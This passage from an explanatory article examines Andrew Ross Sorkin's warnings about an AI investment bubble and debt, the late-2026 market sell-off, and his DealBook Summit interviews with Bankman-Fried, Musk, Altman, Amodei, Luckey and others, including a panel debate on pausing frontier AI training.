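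On 14 November 2025, Bremmer asked Sorkin whether he was hopeful. Sorkin said he liked to think there would not be another 1929, "but I think it's very possible". He then said it was "almost impossible for us not to have another 1999", meaning the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000 and wiped out many companies while the internet carried on. GZERO Media's summary of the interview, *Will "AI euphoria" crash the markets?*, leaves out "I like to think" and so quotes him as saying flatly that there will not be another 1929. He told Remnick that the boom could also go on for many years.

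Sorkin was still hedging in June 2026. He told the Brazilian site InfoMoney that markets had become more dangerous than they used to be (Bocanegra, 2026, *Ambiente dos mercados está mais perigoso do que costumava ser*). Bloomberg (2026) reported the same week that he stopped short of predicting a crash, a milder position than the one he had taken on *60 Minutes*.

### If AI works

On 18 March 2026, in Big Technology Podcast's *Are We Screwed If AI Works?*, Sorkin discussed the danger that AI would hurt the economy by doing what its makers promise, rather than by earning too little. Companies might replace workers faster than those workers could find other jobs, causing a painful period of mass unemployment even if AI eventually made the country richer. AI might also ruin software companies, whose customers could use it instead of buying their products.

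Private equity funds have bought many software companies with borrowed money, often from private credit funds, on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. If the customers leave, the private equity funds and their lenders both lose money. AI could be good enough to destroy a software company's business even while competition keeps AI developers from earning enough to repay their own lenders.

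Mass unemployment had not arrived by late 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 85,000, but that the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent, its lowest since January 2025. The rate fell more because people left the workforce than because they found jobs, so it is weak evidence of a healthy job market. One month's total also doesn't show whether AI contributed to the job losses.

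### The figures at the end of 2026

Sorkin was right about the borrowing, and by late 2026 it had gone further than he described. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports a European Central Bank finding that most of the largest American cloud companies were spending more cash than they brought in and borrowing to cover much of the gap. A year earlier, Sorkin had described such companies as the ones with real money. The bank also cited forecasts that the biggest technology firms' capital spending could total $5.5 trillion by 2030.

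The revenue is harder to judge. At the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, a large sum for a young company, but Xinhua reported that this had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion. That does little to address Sorkin's concern, because Nvidia's sales are largely the spending he was worried about, and they don't show that the buyers will earn it back. To make a 10 percent annual return on $5.5 trillion, the investing companies would need $550 billion a year in profit, 11 times OpenAI's total sales, though they also have many other customers and businesses.

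In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) doubted that today's leading AI companies would capture the profits even if AI paid off, because cheap Chinese models can do most of the same work. He also noted that American productivity was growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average. Krugman, an economist, had called the housing bubble in 2005, but he said he was less sure about this one.

At least part of the debt Sorkin feared nobody could see is disclosed in the footnotes of listed companies' filings. 虎嗅网's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, used company filings to put the obligations of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle at $2.13 trillion. Only $446 billion of this was public debt. Another $831 billion was for leases the companies had signed but not yet put on their balance sheets, and most of the rest was for purchases and construction. Meta, for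 example, recorded only a $2.37 billion investment in its Hyperion data centre, for which a separate company borrowed $27.3 billion. Loans inside private funds are still much harder to trace.

Lenders became more cautious in the autumn. New AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. By late October, yields on some bonds and loans for AI projects had reached double digits, and the cost of insuring Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX debt against default had jumped, according to *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance portal 金融界. But the big technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars that same week, and the trading firm Citadel Securities was not forecasting an imminent credit crunch.

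The technology-heavy Nasdaq index then fell 10 percent in the week ending 20 November, its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Dow both finished more than 10 percent below their recent highs. Shares recovered somewhat at the start of December but dropped again on the 4th, when Oracle hit its lowest price in more than three years.

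Credit tightened before shares fell, which fits Sorkin's theory. But the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the time, ten-year government bonds were yielding about 5 percent, and Nvidia's chief executive had quit and returned within the month. Any of these could have moved prices without a debt crisis. The fall was also still far smaller than the dot-com bust, in which the Nasdaq lost 70 percent by Krugman's figure, although Krugman pointed out that the dot-com bust had also come in stages.

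It is unclear whether losses on AI will spread through the credit system. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, warned that deals that look separate depend on the same customer and so could all go bad together. Practitioners cited by 虎嗅网 thought the danger was limited because data-centre debt was still small relative to the economy, and American banks were strictly regulated and had little leverage. They spoke in August, before the credit market tightened.

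On 4 December 2026 the Dow closed at 50,761, up from somewhere over 45,000 when Sorkin talked to Remnick. The Dow has fewer AI companies than the Nasdaq, but even the Nasdaq's plunge in November had only wiped out its gains for 2026. Anyone who sold everything after hearing Sorkin in the autumn of 2025 had so far gained little by it. People who took Merrill's advice in 1928 similarly saw the market climb for more than a year afterward.

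## Interviewing AI leaders at the DealBook Summit and on CNBC, up to November 2026

At the DealBook Summit, which the Times holds in New York late each year, Sorkin had already interviewed several of the people whose spending worried him in 2025. The summit began around 2011, according to 凤凰网, a Chinese news site. Sorkin interviews most of the main-stage guests himself, one at a time, and the Times publishes the stage interviews afterwards. Smaller groups meet privately in sessions called task forces.

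The summit's audience is largely executives, investors and officials. A ticket cost $2,499 in 2022, and corporate sponsors pay as well. The Times earns money from an event that needs famous guests, so it has a reason to keep them willing to return. The criticism of Sorkin's books as access journalism rests on the same worry.

Summit guests can speak at length to customers and investors, and nobody cuts their answers. They could get that more comfortably elsewhere. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI as perhaps the most extreme case of a technology company "going direct", meaning it reaches the public through social media and its own productions and avoids reporters who ask unwelcome questions. At the summit, Sorkin picks the questions, but an executive who handles them well looks more credible than one who only appears on friendly podcasts.

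### Neumann and Bankman-Fried

Two of Sorkin's best-known interviews had little to do with AI. One was with Adam Neumann, who had run WeWork, a company that took long leases on office buildings and rented out desks by the month. Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in early 2019, although it had lost about $1.9 billion the year before. When it tried to sell shares to the public that autumn, investors balked, and Neumann left. SoftBank, WeWork's largest backer, agreed to give him an exit package reported at up to $1.7 billion while the company prepared to lay off thousands of people.

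Neumann gave Sorkin his first big interview about WeWork in November 2021, and it won a News Emmy in 2022. Neumann admitted that the valuation had gone to his head. Patient interviewing can draw out an admission like that, which no document could have supplied. The admission was also fairly easy to make two years after he had left WeWork and a few weeks after the company had finally gone public.

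Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have. Bankman-Fried was already on the summit's programme, and Sorkin kept him there. Critics objected that the Times was giving a respectable stage to a man who belonged in police custody. Sorkin answered that there were important questions to ask and that nothing was off limits.

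Bankman-Fried appeared by video from the Bahamas on 30 November, against his lawyers' advice. Sorkin read him a letter from a customer who accused Bankman-Fried of stealing his life savings. Sorkin often uses the words of someone with a grievance to ask a hard question, which lets him be blunt without making the accusation himself. He also asked the central question, whether FTX had lent customers' money to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Bankman-Fried said that he had never tried to commit fraud and had not knowingly mixed the funds.

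Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried less than two weeks later. At his trial, FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that he had changed the exchange's code, on Bankman-Fried's instructions, so that Alameda could withdraw more than it had deposited, up to a limit of $65 billion. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts.

The invitation looks defensible in hindsight, although the critics were right that the format let Bankman-Fried present himself as a careless but honest founder, and the audience applauded him at the end. Sorkin asked the right question and got a denial that the jury later rejected, and prosecutors used Bankman-Fried's public explanations when they cross-examined him. Sorkin could not have settled the matter himself, because the best evidence was in the code and in the testimony of colleagues who had pleaded guilty.

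### Musk, Altman and Amodei, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day of the Bankman-Fried interview, and a year later AI was a main subject of the summit. On 29 November 2023, Sorkin interviewed Elon Musk there for roughly 90 minutes, partly about AI. The interview is famous because Musk told advertisers to go fuck themselves after they left X, his social network, over an antisemitic post he had endorsed.

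OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, twelve days earlier and reinstated him within the week. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and had just started a competitor, xAI. He said the public should know why Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had supported the firing, and that he was concerned the company had discovered something dangerous. When Sorkin asked whether he really thought so, Musk said that would be his guess.

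Musk's guess was probably wrong. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a law firm's review, which found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concern about product safety. OpenAI commissioned the review, so it deserves some suspicion, but Helen Toner, a former director, also said the main problem was that the board could not rely on what Altman told it. Sorkin's follow-up was still useful because it made clear that Musk was guessing.

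Sorkin also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk thought AI was less than three years from writing a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's or discovering new physics. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Sorkin the same day that AGI might arrive within five years, but he meant a computer that could do about as well as people on tests. Huang gave the later date for what sounds like the easier achievement. Such forecasts are hard to compare, let alone score, unless the interviewer gets each guest to say what would count as AGI.

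Sorkin interviewed Altman on 4 December 2024. Altman expected AGI sooner than most people did and said that it would "matter much less". He thought many of the dangers people associated with AGI would come later, with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such systems would matter a great deal to anyone with a job. Altman was either using a lower standard for AGI or playing down the consequences of meeting the charter's standard, and his reassurance means little unless it is clear which.

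Altman said he trusted researchers to solve the technical problems of keeping such systems under human control, but admitted that he was an optimist by nature. His optimism is not evidence that the problems are close to being solved.

Altman was more specific about business. Keegan reported in *Sam Altman denies OpenAI’s Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches* that Altman was asked about strains in OpenAI's $13 billion partnership with Microsoft. He admitted to "misalignments or challenges" but said the companies were not disentangling. They renegotiated the following October, and OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. Altman also used the interview to advertise twelve days of product launches, and the chance to promote products is another reason executives accept such interviews.

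Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appeared at the DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025. Much of what he told Sorkin about risk concerned money, though Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. He was confident in the technology but less confident in the economics. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to commit to computing capacity long before it knows how much customers will want. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If the company ordered enough capacity for another tenfold rise and revenue only tripled, it could go bankrupt, but if it ordered too little, it would have to turn customers away.

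Amodei said some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless bets on the assumption that everything would work out. He did not name them, though many listeners assumed he meant OpenAI. His account of the ordering problem was more useful than the jibe because it explained how a sensible company could end up with the debts Sorkin had been warning about, and anyone can later compare it with what Anthropic bought and sold.

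Interviews on *Squawk Box* usually last only minutes. In August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman told the programme that he was willing to keep losing money while the models kept improving. He also said that AGI was "not a super useful term". He may be right, but he had made predictions about AGI at the DealBook Summit eight months earlier.

That October, Huang said on the programme that OpenAI did not yet have the money for the Nvidia systems it planned to buy and would have to get it from sales, new shares or borrowing. Huang, a supplier to OpenAI, had confirmed a central part of Sorkin's argument about an AI bubble in a few minutes of live television. Questions about money suit the format because the answer is often a number or a yes or no, and company accounts eventually show whether it was true.

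### The Times's lawsuit

Sorkin's employer, The New York Times, is in court against OpenAI, a company he covers. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, saying that they had used millions of its articles to train AI models without permission. OpenAI argues that this is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

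Sorkin had raised the subject with Musk a month before the suit. He asked about the idea that AI companies did not train on copyrighted work, and Musk called it a lie. When Sorkin asked what that meant for the lawsuits already under way, Musk joked that by the time courts decided them there would be a "digital god" to ask. After the Times sued, any such question from Sorkin, however reasonable, also involved his employer's interests.

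The case came up openly when Altman took the stage in 2024. He said the Times was on the wrong side of history and suggested that writers and artists needed new ways to earn money from AI. Discussing the case in front of the audience was better than ignoring it, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest. The Times stands to collect damages if it wins, and Sorkin is both a senior journalist there and the public face of one of its businesses. He might be tempted to press Altman harder on the paper's behalf, or to go easier on him to avoid looking partisan. The Times also has an interest on the other side, because in May 2025 it agreed to license its journalism to Amazon for use in AI.

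### The summit of 18 November 2026

The 2026 summit took place at Lincoln Center two weeks after the midterm elections, in which Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Sorkin had announced that the guests would include Vice President JD Vance, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, Altman and Musk, and had invited readers to send him questions.

Musk joined by video from China. *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses* (Commander, 2026) covers part of the conversation, in which Musk said he felt foolish for having spent so much on the elections. The Times had put the sum at nearly $475 million. When Musk called himself "ideologically quite moderate", Sorkin challenged him with his public record, bringing up his support for Trump's movement and his views on immigration in Europe.

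Claims by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the $90 billion drone and weapons maker Anduril, were harder to check. Apple, Microsoft, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration had all recently suffered large outages, and officials denied that the United States was under cyberattack. *Palmer Luckey doesn't deny he's a doomsday prepper* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Sorkin pressed Luckey on remarks he had made backstage about a possible cyber war. Luckey hinted that the public would soon learn what was really happening, then talked about sophisticated attacks that use AI against old systems whose owners are slow to replace them.

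Sorkin was right to make a private remark public, but the audience heard only a hint, with no evidence. The general point about old systems may well be true, but it doesn't show what caused these outages. Luckey also sells military technology, so he benefits if people believe an attack has begun. The conversation moved on to whether he was preparing for a catastrophe, and he said he owned an underground missile base. He advised keeping three days of food and water at home.

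Sorkin also put to Luckey a criticism from Wes Bryant, a retired master sergeant, about the influence of defence contractors in Trump's Pentagon. Vespa (2026) thought Luckey won the exchange easily, in *NYT Columnist Thought He Had a Tough Question*, written for the conservative site Townhall. Luckey granted that people should take his views with "a pinch of salt" because he makes weapons, but said presidents had sought advice from industry since the Second World War. He bet that Sorkin would not refuse a seat on a presidential council on journalism. He also said Sorkin would never have asked such a question about Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, when Schmidt was on the Defense Innovation Board under President Biden.

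The first part is a fair defence of listening to contractors, though it leaves out how to stop them from steering contracts to themselves. The comparison with Schmidt is wrong. Schmidt chaired that board from 2016 to 2020, under Obama and Trump, and reporters did question his position. In 2022 CNBC, Sorkin's own network, reported on the AI investments Schmidt had made while leading a federal commission on AI and national security. An interviewer would need to know those dates to correct the claim on the spot, and a clip of a confident answer can spread online without the correction.

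#### Altman on Anthropic

Altman appeared with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Someone, possibly Sorkin, asked him directly about Anthropic's safety practices. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that he said he didn't know, and that "they also don't really know what we're doing". He thought it was bad for companies to race while knowing so little about each other's work, and he called for more caution.

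Altman had an obvious interest in raising doubts about a competitor that was about to go public, particularly as OpenAI plans to do the same. *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he expected OpenAI to go public "at some point" and thought AI valuations would rise and fall around a strong trend. But his answer also raised doubts about OpenAI. If neither company knows how the other manages its most powerful models, an investor or a voter knows even less, and a rival's opinion is poor evidence either way, which is a good argument for letting outsiders test both.

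Altman's call for caution also sounded different from what he had said the month before. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reported that he was resisting Anthropic's call for slower development and arguing that the world should accept some scams, hacks and other misuse because AI's benefits were much larger. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company might tolerate misuse of its released products while being more careful about what it builds next. Still, "more caution" commits OpenAI to nothing until somebody gets Altman to say which model the company would delay, or what test result would make it stop.

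Twelve days later, on 30 November, OpenAI gave a partial answer. Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). There is no reason to think the interview prompted the proposal. Altman had already hinted at a safety pact between companies in September (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026).

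A live interview can put an executive's position on the record, show where it has changed and, as it did here, get him to admit ignorance. But it can't establish whether a model is safe, which would take test results, records of what went wrong inside the company, and staff willing to talk without their boss present. The New Yorker's Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent a year and a half investigating Altman for a profile published in April 2026, which questioned his honesty. Sorkin used to work more like that when he reported on mergers, but on stage his only sources are the people he is interviewing, in this case two from the same company.

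Sorkin's guests do not answer every question. Altman praised Huang but would not say whether Huang should return to Nvidia. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and nearly 200,000 people had signed a petition asking the company to reinstate him. OpenAI runs its models on Nvidia's chips and had received $30 billion from Nvidia that year, so Altman had good reason not to take a position.

#### The panel on pausing AI

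The summit's sharpest argument about safety took place without Sorkin, on an AGI panel moderated by Michael Barbaro, host of the Times podcast *The Daily* (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, the months of computation that produce a new frontier model. He said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years and the elections had now given politicians room for a blunter measure.

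Under his plan, companies could keep selling access to their existing models and keep training specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They would use the time to make existing models more reliable and harder to misuse, and to help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Max Hodak, who co-founded Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Three years after Musk and Huang gave Sorkin their forecasts, Hodak also said that today's models already count as AGI.

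Hodak's objection is weaker against a short pause than against the indefinite one Hendrycks wants. The biggest training runs need enormous data centres that draw as much power as a city, and a government can find those without spying on everybody. But each year developers need less computing to get the same ability. A lasting pause would have to cover smaller and smaller machines, and inspectors would eventually be looking into ordinary companies and universities. Hendrycks would need to say how small a machine the pause would cover, and what he would do about a dangerous model trained on a smaller one.
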